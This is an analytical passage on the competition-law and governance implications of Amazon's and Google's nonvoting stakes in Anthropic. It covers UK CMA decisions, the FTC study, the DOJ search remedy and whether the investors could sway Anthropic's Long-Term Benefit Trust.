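Amazon's incentive is larger than its 14.6% stake suggests, because its unconverted notes also gain value when Anthropic does well. If Nova lost 100 customers in the same way, Amazon's shares would return $4,380. Counting the notes as shares would raise its stake to 23.6% and the return to $7,080. Amazon's investment in OpenAI adds to the incentive. If another 40 customers went to OpenAI at the same profit, and Amazon owned 5% of OpenAI, it would get back another $2,000.

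O'Brien and Salop also show that a small stake with control can be worse for competition than a full merger. If Google could set Claude's price, it might raise it enough to drive away 100 customers and lose Anthropic $100,000. Google would bear 13.4% of that loss, or $13,400. If 30 of those customers switched to Gemini and each earned Google $1,000, Google's $30,000 gain would exceed its share of the loss. If Google owned all of Anthropic, it would bear the whole loss and have no such incentive. Class N shares deny Google and Amazon votes, which makes this more serious harm much less likely.

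This concern is much older than AI. In 1990 the US Justice Department allowed the razor company Gillette to keep a 22.9% nonvoting stake in the parent company of its rival Wilkinson Sword, provided that Gillette did not try to influence the parent. Such conditions limit the investor's influence but leave its financial interest in place.

### Why the effect may be small

In the Gemini example, Google recovers only about 4% of the profit it loses on departing customers, compared with 30% under a full merger. The 4% matters only when a price rise is already close to profitable, and it falls to about 3% if calculated with Google's fully diluted stake of 9.8%.

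Strong competition from other companies reduces the effect further. Customers who leave Gemini can switch to OpenAI's models or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If only ten of the 100 lost customers switched to Claude, Google's return would fall to $1,340. If the price rise drove away 200 customers instead of 100, Google would lose far more than its stake could return.

Google's cloud business gives it a reason to keep Gemini cheap. A company that uses Gemini often pays Google for data storage and other services too. Suppose 20 of the 100 lost customers also moved those services, which had earned Google $500 per customer, to another cloud. Google would lose $10,000, more than twice what its Anthropic stake returned.

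Google's profits as Anthropic's reseller and chip supplier have the opposite effect, because Google can earn money when a Gemini customer switches to Claude. If five of the 30 customers who switched bought Claude through Google's marketplace, and Google earned $1,000 in fees on each, it would receive $5,000, more than its stake would return from all 30. The gain on chips may be smaller, because a new Claude customer adds to Google's chip revenue only if Anthropic spends more than its minimum commitment.

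The employees who set Gemini's prices may also ignore the Anthropic stake. If Google judges them by Gemini's sales, they have little reason to give up customers for a gain that appears elsewhere in Alphabet's accounts. The theory assumes that a company maximizes its total profit, which large companies do not always manage to do.

The stake also gives Google a small reason to treat Claude fairly on its marketplace, since Google would bear 13.4% of any value Anthropic lost.

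### The companies' case for the arrangement

Anthropic presents its cloud partnerships as an advantage. In the draft that 龙 describes, it says that the sales networks of Amazon, Google and Microsoft let it reach existing cloud customers on a scale that no single organization could easily match. Marketplace sales accounted for almost half of Anthropic's revenue growth between 2024 and 2025. Some of those customers would have bought Claude directly, so the marketplaces added less than that share, but a young company would have struggled to negotiate with thousands of large businesses alone.

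Customers also get more choice. A business can compare Claude with other developers' models on Bedrock without opening a new account for each, and switch if another is better or cheaper. Because all three large clouds sell Claude, a business can also change cloud providers without giving up the model. An exclusive arrangement with one cloud would have restricted customers much more.

The investments also helped create a competitor to the investors' own products. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023, when Amazon and Google first invested. If Claude would have been weak without their money, customers probably gained far more from having it as a strong alternative than they lost from Google and Amazon competing slightly less hard with Gemini and Nova.

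This argument is stronger for the early investments than for those made in 2026, when Anthropic could probably have raised the same money from investors that do not sell competing models.

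## How competition authorities have judged the deals

No competition authority has decided whether Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic harm competition. The UK authority closed two inquiries in 2024 because it lacked jurisdiction. The US Federal Trade Commission published a study in January 2025 without reaching a verdict, and two months later the US Justice Department dropped an attempt to make Google sell its stake. In 2026, after these events, Amazon and Google paid about $40 billion of their combined $51 billion investment.

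### What the law counts as influence

Before an authority can judge an investment, it usually has to show that its merger law covers the deal. A minority stake without voting rights may fall outside that law.

In the UK, the investor must have at least material influence, meaning it can affect a company's commercial policy even if it cannot dictate it. The higher levels are de facto control, where the investor decides the policy in practice, and a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews UK mergers, considers votes and board seats, as well as supply contracts, loans and the investor's standing in the industry. In 2020 it found that a 16% stake and a board seat would give Amazon material influence over the food delivery company Deliveroo, but it then allowed the investment.

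EU merger rules apply only when an investor gains decisive influence, usually the power to choose a company's senior managers or to block its budget or business plan. The airline Ryanair once owned almost 30% of its rival Aer Lingus. The European Commission blocked a full takeover in 2007 but could not make Ryanair sell its existing shares, because they did not give it decisive influence. UK authorities later found that the same shares gave Ryanair material influence, and in 2013 they ordered it to cut its stake to 5%.

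US merger law can apply to an investor that has no influence over the company. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy any part of another's stock if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". According to the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a minority stake could do this if the investor influences the company's decisions, competes less hard against it, or learns its confidential information. Nonvoting shares mainly reduce the risk of influence. But the authorities have to prove likely harm to competition, which is harder than proving influence.

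Section 7 exempts stock that a company buys solely for investment, as long as it does not use the stock to reduce competition. In 1957 the Supreme Court denied this exemption to du Pont, a chemical company that owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabric. The court found that du Pont had used its stake to win General Motors' business. It ruled against du Pont even though the company had bought the shares about 30 years before the government sued. Amazon and Google also sell to Anthropic, so they might struggle to argue that they are only investors, although they, unlike du Pont, have no votes in the company they partly own.

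### The UK decision on Amazon

The CMA decided on 27 September 2024 that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. The full text, the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), lists five parts of the deal:

- Amazon lent $4 billion through two notes that could convert into nonvoting shares.
- Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, without exclusivity.
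- Anthropic promised to keep offering its models on Bedrock.
- Amazon could use those models in its own services.
- Amazon could consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and raise concerns about them.

The consultation rights gave Amazon formal access to Anthropic's managers without a vote or a board seat. The CMA blacked out the list of issues they covered, and it is unclear whether the rights continued after the listing.

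To have jurisdiction, the CMA had to find material influence and show that the deal passed one of two size tests. Under the turnover test, Anthropic's UK sales had to exceed £70 million in its last financial year. Under the share of supply test, Amazon and Anthropic together had to account for at least 25% of some kind of good or service in the UK.

Anthropic did not meet the turnover test because its worldwide revenue in 2023 was $41 million, or about £32 million, less than half of what it needed from UK customers alone. The CMA then defined and measured the services that both companies supplied in various ways, but their share never reached 25%.

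Because the deal met neither size test, the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon maintained throughout that it had none. The CMA noted that consultation rights could contribute to such influence, as could computing or distribution contracts that made a developer dependent on the supplier.

The decision covered only the first $4 billion. Amazon announced another $4 billion eight weeks later, and its total is now $18 billion.

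### The UK decision on Google

While examining Amazon in April 2024, the CMA learned that Google had consultation rights too, under a side letter (an agreement separate from the main contracts) that Google and Anthropic first signed in October 2022. The CMA opened a formal inquiry on 24 October 2024 and closed it on 19 November, according to the timetable in its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

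In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

Google had no votes and no right to a board seat. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also considered whether Anthropic might defer to Google because of Google's expertise in AI. It found no sign of this and pointed out that Amazon and other investors also had expertise.

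Anthropic seemed to have avoided depending on any one company. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, but Anthropic sold Claude directly, through Amazon's Bedrock and through Google, and it kept raising money from a range of investors. The contracts did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for its commercial decisions.

The CMA also read many internal documents from the two companies. They showed frequent contact, but mostly about technical work on the computing and distribution agreements. This evidence, now more than two years old, is the most useful in the decision because it shows how the companies behaved and not only what their contracts allowed.

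| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| Material influence | Undecided | None found |
| UK turnover above £70 million | No | No |
| Share of supply of 25% or more | No | Undecided |

The two decisions rest on different grounds, probably because Google had the stronger competing model. The CMA described Gemini and Claude as two of the world's leading models, so it would have been hard to rule out a combined share of 25%. Amazon's Titan models were much weaker at the time. In Google's case, the CMA did not need to settle the share because it could clearly judge Google's influence from the documents.

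The CMA did not assess whether either stake reduced competition, because it had no power to review the deals. The press typically described the decisions as clearances, as in Computing's headline *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic*.

The CMA's decisions on Microsoft show how much a developer's dependence can matter. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024) explains that the CMA found Microsoft's agreements with Mistral, a French AI company, too small to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI, however, had received about $13 billion from Microsoft and had long used it as its exclusive cloud provider. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but it closed the case because that influence had not grown into de facto control.

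### The FTC's study

The FTC began its inquiry in January 2024 under its chair, Lina Khan. It sent orders to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers and documents even from companies it does not suspect of breaking the law. Khan wanted to know whether the cloud companies had demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their investments, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024).

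The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), is based mainly on documents that the five companies supplied up to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, it does not name the companies in most of its findings. A finding about "at least one" partnership may therefore concern Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI rather than either of Anthropic's.

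Staff found that the investors' rights varied. At least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud. Several contracts restricted how developers could work with other cloud companies. Some companies recognised in internal documents that the investor might one day buy the developer outright.

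Staff cited public reports that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. The minimums in the 2026 contracts are about 27 times as large for Amazon and about 40 times as large for Google.

Internal documents suggested that several companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the two. One document listed a large cloud commitment first among the reasons for a partnership. According to another, if the developer ran out of money, the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. A supplier that can do this loses less from a dispute, so its threat to withdraw capacity is more believable.

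Staff also found that investors received sensitive information. At least one cloud company saw customer numbers and revenue trends from its partner's direct sales, which a supplier would not normally know. At least one cloud company had access to the answers its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on them. Some partners exchanged employees, and one company described this as the main way to pass on technical knowledge.

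Anthropic may have shared less with its investors than OpenAI did. While Khan was at the FTC, The Information reported that Microsoft had the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 (the numbers that make up the trained model), but that Amazon and Google had no access to Anthropic's weights.

The report also raises a concern about developers outside the partnerships. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed AI chips for short periods. If a cloud company reserves scarce chips for a developer it partly owns, that developer's smaller competitors may have to wait or pay more, even if the cloud company never influences the developer.

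Staff did not decide whether any of this reduced competition or broke the law. They said this would require evidence from other companies in the market, which they had not collected.

Khan drew a firmer conclusion when the FTC published the report, saying that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but objected to the chapter on possible effects (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson considered the study too quick and narrow to support predictions and advised readers to skip that chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He became the FTC's chair three days later.

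*FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, from the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, gives a more hostile reading, arguing that the FTC investigated and "found nothing". The FTC's report does not accuse anyone of a violation, but the agency's staff had not set out to test for one. Ferguson's criticism is better supported, and it applies equally to anyone who cites the study as proof that the partnerships are harmless.

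### The attempt to make Google sell

The US Justice Department came closest to ending one of the stakes, Google's, in a case about internet search. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November the department proposed remedies that included requiring Google to sell its interests in AI companies that could compete with search. People were starting to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and the department did not want Google to own part of its own potential rivals.

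In February 2025, Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money, which would help larger AI companies, including Google. The objection was plausible at the time because Anthropic was private, few buyers could afford a stake that size, and a seller with a deadline would have had to accept a low price.

The department withdrew the proposal in March 2025, saying it could have unintended consequences in a changing industry. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He restricted Google's exclusive distribution contracts, including those for Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Because the department had dropped its request, he did not have to decide whether the Anthropic stake harmed competition.

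Anthropic's objection would be weaker today because its shares now trade on a stock exchange. But a court would still have to give Google plenty of time to sell.

### Reviews of the 2026 investments

No competition authority appears to have announced a review of the 2026 investments or of the conversion of Amazon's notes. Authorities often make early inquiries in private, so some may be under way.

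The form of the investments helps explain the US authorities' silence. Companies must notify the authorities before many large purchases of voting stock, but generally not before buying nonvoting stock or notes that convert into it. Passive investors are also exempt when they buy up to 10% of a company's voting stock. The agencies have long regarded competing with the company as inconsistent with passive investment, so Amazon and Google would probably not qualify for this exemption, but they don't need it for Class N shares, which are nonvoting.

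The FTC's current investigation of Anthropic concerns safety and consumer protection, not who owns the company. In September 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into AI companies over potential harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The following month, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

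The FTC lists two relevant European inquiries from early 2024. The European Commission considered whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and later concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control. Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic and no known veto over its plans, so it would also be hard to show that they had lasting control, as the EU's test requires. France's competition authority examined the AI industry, including the Anthropic investments. In June 2024 it recommended more openness about large technology companies' minority stakes but took no action against the investors.

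US Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Google and Microsoft in April 2025 to ask about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively. They were concerned that such deals could get around antitrust law, reduce competition and raise prices. The letters predate the 2026 investments, and it is unclear whether any member of Congress has asked for a review of those.

### Applying the UK tests to 2026

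In January 2025 the UK raised its turnover threshold for merger review to £100 million and added a hybrid test for deals involving a large company. The hybrid test does not require the two companies to supply the same thing. In early 2026 the government consulted on making the share of supply and material influence tests more predictable, which could narrow them.

| Test | Rule since January 2025 | Likely result for Anthropic |
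|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Target's UK turnover above £100 million | Probably met |
| Share of supply | Combined UK share of at least 25%, and one company with UK turnover above £10 million | Possible for Google, less likely for Amazon |
| Hybrid | One company with a UK share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, the other active in the UK | Met for Google, possible for Amazon |
| Influence | At least material influence | Open |

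Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, or roughly £3.5 billion. The company would pass the turnover test if about 3% of that came from the UK, which is close to the UK's share of the world economy. It should pass easily on its 2026 accounts, because revenue in the first nine months alone was $33.3 billion, and less than half a percent of that from the UK would be enough.

An example with invented figures shows how the share of supply test could apply if the CMA looked at AI models that UK businesses buy for use in their own software. If Claude had 20% of those sales, Gemini 10% and Nova 2%, Google and Anthropic would meet the test with a combined 30%, but Amazon and Anthropic would not, with a combined 22%. The result would depend on how the CMA defined the service.

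Google would pass the hybrid test in any case, because it handles more than 90% of UK internet searches and Anthropic does business in the UK. Amazon might pass because of its cloud business, which the CMA has estimated receives 30% to 40% of UK cloud spending. The size tests that ended the Amazon inquiry in 2024 would therefore probably not end it now, and the CMA would have to answer the question it left open.

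Some of the CMA's reasons for finding that Google had no material influence over Anthropic still hold. Google has no votes, and Anthropic has more suppliers than it did in 2024. Anthropic also depends much less on Google for money. The CMA's guidance gives the example of a lender gaining influence by threatening to withdraw a loan unless the borrower changes its policy. Google has less leverage of this kind because its remaining $10 billion is small next to Anthropic's cash.

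Other reasons have weakened since 2024, when the CMA could point out that Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider. Anthropic has since promised to spend more with Google than with Amazon, and it now relies more on the cloud marketplaces for its sales.

The guidance also allows the CMA to consider whether a company avoids strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with an investor, so an investor could have material influence without asking for anything. The CMA would look in internal documents for evidence of this, such as a plan that Anthropic dropped because managers thought Amazon would object. The public evidence suggests that Amazon does not have this kind of influence, since it reportedly accepted less favourable prices for Claude in 2026.

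On these facts, the CMA would probably reach the same conclusion about Google as in 2024, though with less confidence. Its decision on Amazon is harder to predict because it has never ruled on Amazon's influence over Anthropic. Amazon's convertible notes add little to the case, since converting all of them would only give Amazon more non-voting shares.

A deadline could also prevent a review. The CMA normally has four months to refer a deal for an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal is completed or when the important facts become public. Google's purchase at the listing closed on 20 November 2026, which gives the CMA until about 20 March 2027. The CMA can sometimes treat purchases within two years as a single deal, so Google's earlier payments in 2026 might also count. The period for Amazon's last known share purchase, made in the second quarter, has probably ended.

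Google is also subject to a separate reporting rule. The CMA gave it "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, and companies with that status must generally report a deal that takes their stake in another company to 15% or more. Google's 14.99% cap would keep it just below that level, although Google agreed to a cap well before it received that status.

If the CMA found material influence, it would still have to show that the stake was likely to reduce competition substantially. It could consider whether a share of Anthropic's profits makes Google compete less hard, and whether Google gives its own models priority for chips.

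### Khan's objection and the case for the investments

When Anthropic listed its shares, Khan told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports. Of the three conditions she was looking for in 2024, Anthropic's public terms clearly include only one, the commitment to spend money on the investors' clouds, but that commitment is far larger now. Neither investor has a board seat or exclusivity.

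The companies argue that their money created competition. Computing quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying after the UK decision that the company's investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI". After the Google decision, Anthropic told the East Anglian Daily Times that it was independent. Anthropic's growth supports Amazon's claim for the early investments. A strict rule against such stakes could leave future start-ups without similar support.

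Opinion on this only partly follows party lines. Ferguson, who rejected the FTC staff's predictions, also wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies. He wanted the FTC to prevent those companies from weakening that challenge by controlling AI developers. He and Khan differed mainly on how much evidence the FTC needed before warning the public.

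Most of the conflicts Khan describes come from Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic. If Google sold all its shares, it would still supply Anthropic's chips, see Anthropic's sales on Google's marketplace and compete with it through Gemini, but would have less reason to want Anthropic to succeed. A forced sale would do little about Google's access to information or its control over scarce capacity. Rules that kept Anthropic's data from Google's Gemini sales staff, or stopped Google from putting its own models first when chips ran short, would address those problems more directly.

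The same contracts weaken the defence that the investors are passive, because Amazon and Google make decisions under them that affect Anthropic every day.

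## Whether the stakes give power over the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and the board appoints the chief executive. An investor that could rewrite the Trust's powers could therefore change who runs Anthropic, even without a vote for directors. Amazon and Google cannot rewrite those powers themselves, but some of the people who can change the Trust also run Anthropic, which relies on the two companies for much of the computing power it needs.

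### What the Trust can do

The Trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. If the trustees think one of these four has neglected Anthropic's public purpose, they can remove that director without asking other shareholders. Zinner notes that one of the four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval must come from someone outside the Trust, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

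Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware law allows, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), a paper by three lawyers who helped design the Trust for Anthropic. Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as someone's children, who can go to court if the trustees mismanage it, but Anthropic's Trust has no such beneficiaries. The lawyers write that its trustees must use their powers to make sure the company combines profit with its public purpose.

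The Trust has places for five trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four who held office in October 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard

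Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing a new trustee. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so management hears about an appointment in advance. Amazon and Google have no known part in the process. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its investors.

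The Trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, under the charter in force before the listing, these included handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. If Anthropic's managers wanted to give a cloud company a copy of its best model, the trustees could not forbid it, but they could urge their directors to vote against the plan and replace any who refused.

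A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says that the Trust can block important decisions. Anthropic and its lawyers describe only a right to be notified, so the article may mean that the Trust can block decisions through its directors.

Trustees do not manage Anthropic. In its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme events and long-range issues, for instance by making sure that managers had reason to test models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. The trustees can advise managers, but they cannot sign a chip contract or dismiss the chief executive, though the directors they elect can vote on such matters.

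### How the Trust filled its seats

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. When Anthropic closed its Series C round in 2023, it created Class T and gave investors in that and later rounds a board seat of their own.

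Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Shah, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, giving the Trust a majority within four years.

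The trustees made appointments slowly. The first director they chose, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024, about a year after the Series C round, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Matheny and Christiano had left the Trust by the spring of 2024, and more than a year passed before Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust seems to have had fewer than five trustees ever since the end of 2023.

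Cuéllar resigned in August 2026, seven months after his appointment, to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who might want a job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. The concern is also more about trustees' independence from management than from Amazon or Google.

The Trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026, within the four-year limit. It had filled all four seats before Kreps resigned in May, but his seat was still empty in early October, when loops described the board.

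| Director | Elected by, before the listing | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | President and chair of the board |
| Yasmin Razavi | Voting preferred shareholders | |
| Reed Hastings | The Trust | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | Safety and risk committee |
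| Vacant | The Trust | |

While the seat was empty, the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust therefore lacked a majority, though its trustees had the right to gain one at any time by electing a fourth director.

Earlier versions of the charter limited the Trust's majority in another way. According to loops, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. The Trust's directors could not have taken those decisions alone, since three directors out of five make 60% and four out of seven make 57%. The September 2026 charter no longer contained the rule. Amazon and Google would not have benefited from it directly, since they had no vote for the preferred shareholders' director.

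### The 2023 rules for changing the Trust

Morley and his co-authors describe three ways to change the Trust's powers in any important respect:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the board agree to it, but only until the Trust can elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders approves it without the trustees.

The time limit on agreements with the board makes sense because the trustees could otherwise rewrite their own powers with the help of directors they chose.

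Anthropic called the shareholder supermajority a "failsafe" because the Trust was an experiment and the company thought it was unlikely to get the design right the first time. The lawyers add that the failsafe protects shareholders if the trustees act badly. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power, but neither Anthropic nor the lawyers published the percentages in 2023.

It is unclear how shareholders could override the Trust, because Delaware's rule on class votes gives the Trust a veto over harmful changes to its own share. The September 2026 charter also required the Trust's consent to turn Class T into ordinary stock, and loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, the document that governs the trustees. Shareholders might, for example, amend that agreement to replace the trustees, and the new trustees could then consent to changing the charter.

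### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, drew attention to the failsafe. He argued that nobody outside Anthropic could judge the Trust without knowing how large a supermajority could override it. If a few investors held a large part of the stock, they might reach the threshold easily, and he named Amazon and Google as possible examples.

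Anthropic replied in *TIME* magazine in May 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so their stakes would not count towards the supermajority. This answered the argument about the two companies, but left open whether other investors, employees and the co-founders together had enough votes to reach a supermajority, and the thresholds stayed secret.

Leaving nonvoting shares out of the count also makes it easier for the other shareholders to override the Trust. Suppose a company has 100 shares, 28 of them nonvoting, and the threshold is 75%. If every share counted, supporters of an override would need 75 shares, and the holders of the 28 could block them because only 72 others exist. If only the 72 voting shares count, supporters need 54. Without votes, Amazon and Google therefore cannot remove the Trust or stop others from removing it.

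Stein-Perlman argued mainly from missing information and presented his conclusion as a possibility. The secrecy lasted more than two years. As late as 22 October 2026, the article in Bilanz described the Trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus as Exhibit 99.1.

### Founders and employees

Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the October filing that Anthropic's co-founders and employees can together use the failsafe to overrule the Trust.

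Employees would presumably vote on the Trust through Class E shares, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes on only a few matters. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so Google could not gain votes on the Trust by hiring Anthropic's engineers.

The share classes fit Mowshowitz's reading. The co-founders have 50.1% of the general vote through Class F, so if a simple majority could change the Trust, they could do it alone. A separate class for employees makes more sense if Anthropic wanted their agreement on matters where the co-founders could otherwise outvote them. It also preserves employees' say as public investors own more of the Class A stock.

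The size of the required majority matters much more to the co-founders than to Amazon and Google. The co-founders have about 59% of the general vote, including their Class A shares. If a change needed 75% of that vote, they would need about two-fifths of the other Class A holders' votes. Amazon and Google would contribute nothing toward the required majority, whether it was 60%, 75% or 90%.

The co-founders and employees could change the Trust's rules or end it, but they would rarely have a decision to overrule, because the Trust makes few apart from electing and removing directors. Changing or ending the Trust would be a public and probably bitter step for a company that presents it as a safeguard. They might never need to do so, since trustees who knew that the co-founders and staff opposed them might hesitate to replace directors in order to remove Dario Amodei.

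Once most of the co-founders had left Founder LLC, Class F would end, and Class A holders would elect the three directors outside the Trust's control. Mowshowitz expects that the Trust would then run Anthropic. It would be the most powerful body there, with four seats and no founders' bloc to override it. But its power would still depend on whom it elected, and the directors would still have to balance the shareholders' interests against the public's.

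KSL reports that Anthropic has also planned for the end of Class T. If someone not bound by Anthropic's mission obtained that share, the company's rules would still require the directors to follow its public-purpose provisions. The directors would therefore have a duty to the public, but no independent trustees could replace them if they neglected it.

### Why Amazon and Google cannot change the Trust themselves

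The case that the two investors have no power over the Trust is short:

1. Changing the Trust takes either the trustees' consent or enough votes from others with a say.
2. Amazon and Google do not choose the trustees and have no votes to cast.
3. Amazon and Google therefore cannot change the Trust.

The stakes give Amazon and Google no formal control over the Trust, because neither company has a vote on changes to it. But this does not rule out leverage. The co-founders, employees and trustees could all agree to a change because Amazon or Google had offered something in return or threatened to withhold something.

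There are also some less direct ways in which the shares themselves could matter.

### Sales, class votes and lawsuits

If Amazon and Google sold all their shares to unaffiliated buyers, the buyers could not change the Trust without the co-founders while Class F lasted. The sale would also give Amazon and Google no lasting power over Anthropic unless they had an understanding with the buyers.

After Class F ended, the buyers would have 28% of the general vote. That would still be far too little to remove the Trust, but enough to prevent others from reaching a 75% supermajority. A sale could make the Trust harder to change, depending on who bought the shares.

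The class vote that Amazon and Google have as Class N holders gives them little power over the Trust. They have never had a right to elect directors, so moving the Trust's four board seats to someone else would not reduce their rights. They could block a package of changes that also reduced Class N's own rights, but Anthropic could avoid that by leaving those rights unchanged.

A large stake may give its owner more influence in court. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees, so its founding document can name others who may do so. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough percentage of its equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention equity but not votes when they describe this rule. If the current agreement keeps the rule and counts Class N shares, Amazon and Google could easily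 qualify.

They could then ask a judge to make the trustees follow the agreement. For example, if the trustees announced that they would ignore shareholders' financial interests, Amazon could argue that they were breaching their duty to balance those interests with the public's. Amazon could not ask the judge to appoint its preferred directors. Such a lawsuit would probably fail if the trustees had weighed both interests, but the prospect of one might make them more cautious.

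The holding period may be meant to stop short-term speculators from suing. Without it, a fund could buy shares after a safety delay had lowered the price and immediately sue the trustees. It would not stop Amazon or Google, which both first invested in 2023 or earlier.

### A deal that requires a change

Investors have used funding to change an AI company's governance before. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, which a nonprofit then controlled. SoftBank could invest less if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, but the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board.

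Suppose that in 2028 Anthropic urgently needs another three gigawatts of computing power, and Google offers it if the Trust gives up two of its four board seats. Google would have no vote on this, but the co-founders and employees might vote for the change or press the trustees to accept it, because they would know that refusing might leave Anthropic behind its competitors.

The earlier condition for a threat to work, *p* × *H* > *G*, applies here too. For most employees and customers who value the Trust, the loss from giving in (*G*) might be large. The co-founders differ because the Trust's directors can dismiss those who run the company. A co-founder who already found the Trust inconvenient would lose little by weakening it and could blame Google for the change.

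Google's power over the Trust therefore depends heavily on what the co-founders want. If they are determined to keep the Trust, Google would have to make a threat severe enough to change their minds. If they want to weaken it, Google's demand might only give them an excuse to do so.

The known terms of the 2026 deals contain no sign of a condition on the Trust, and Rijo's list of what Anthropic blacked out covers prices, targets and amounts of capacity, not governance. With about $248 billion in cash, Anthropic has little reason to accept one for money alone, though a shortage of chips would put it under more pressure to do so.

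Amazon and Google may not want a weaker Trust. Some businesses choose Claude partly because they regard Anthropic as careful, and a public fight over the Trust could drive them away, which would reduce the value of both stakes. Amazon and Google would have a clearer reason to act against the Trust if the trustees were about to do something costly, such as elect directors who wanted to stop developing larger models.

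### Trustees and directors who fear losing a supplier

Amazon or Google could affect the Trust's decisions without asking for any change to its rules. Suppose the trustees are considering a board candidate who has called for the break-up of large cloud companies. Anthropic's managers warn that Google might respond by supplying its next chips to other customers first. The trustees choose someone else, although Google has made no threat and may not know about the candidate.

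The trustees might be right to take a supplier's displeasure into account, because their duty is to help Anthropic pursue its purpose, and the company cannot study or sell advanced AI without chips. But Amazon and Google could then influence the makeup of the board just by being important to Anthropic.

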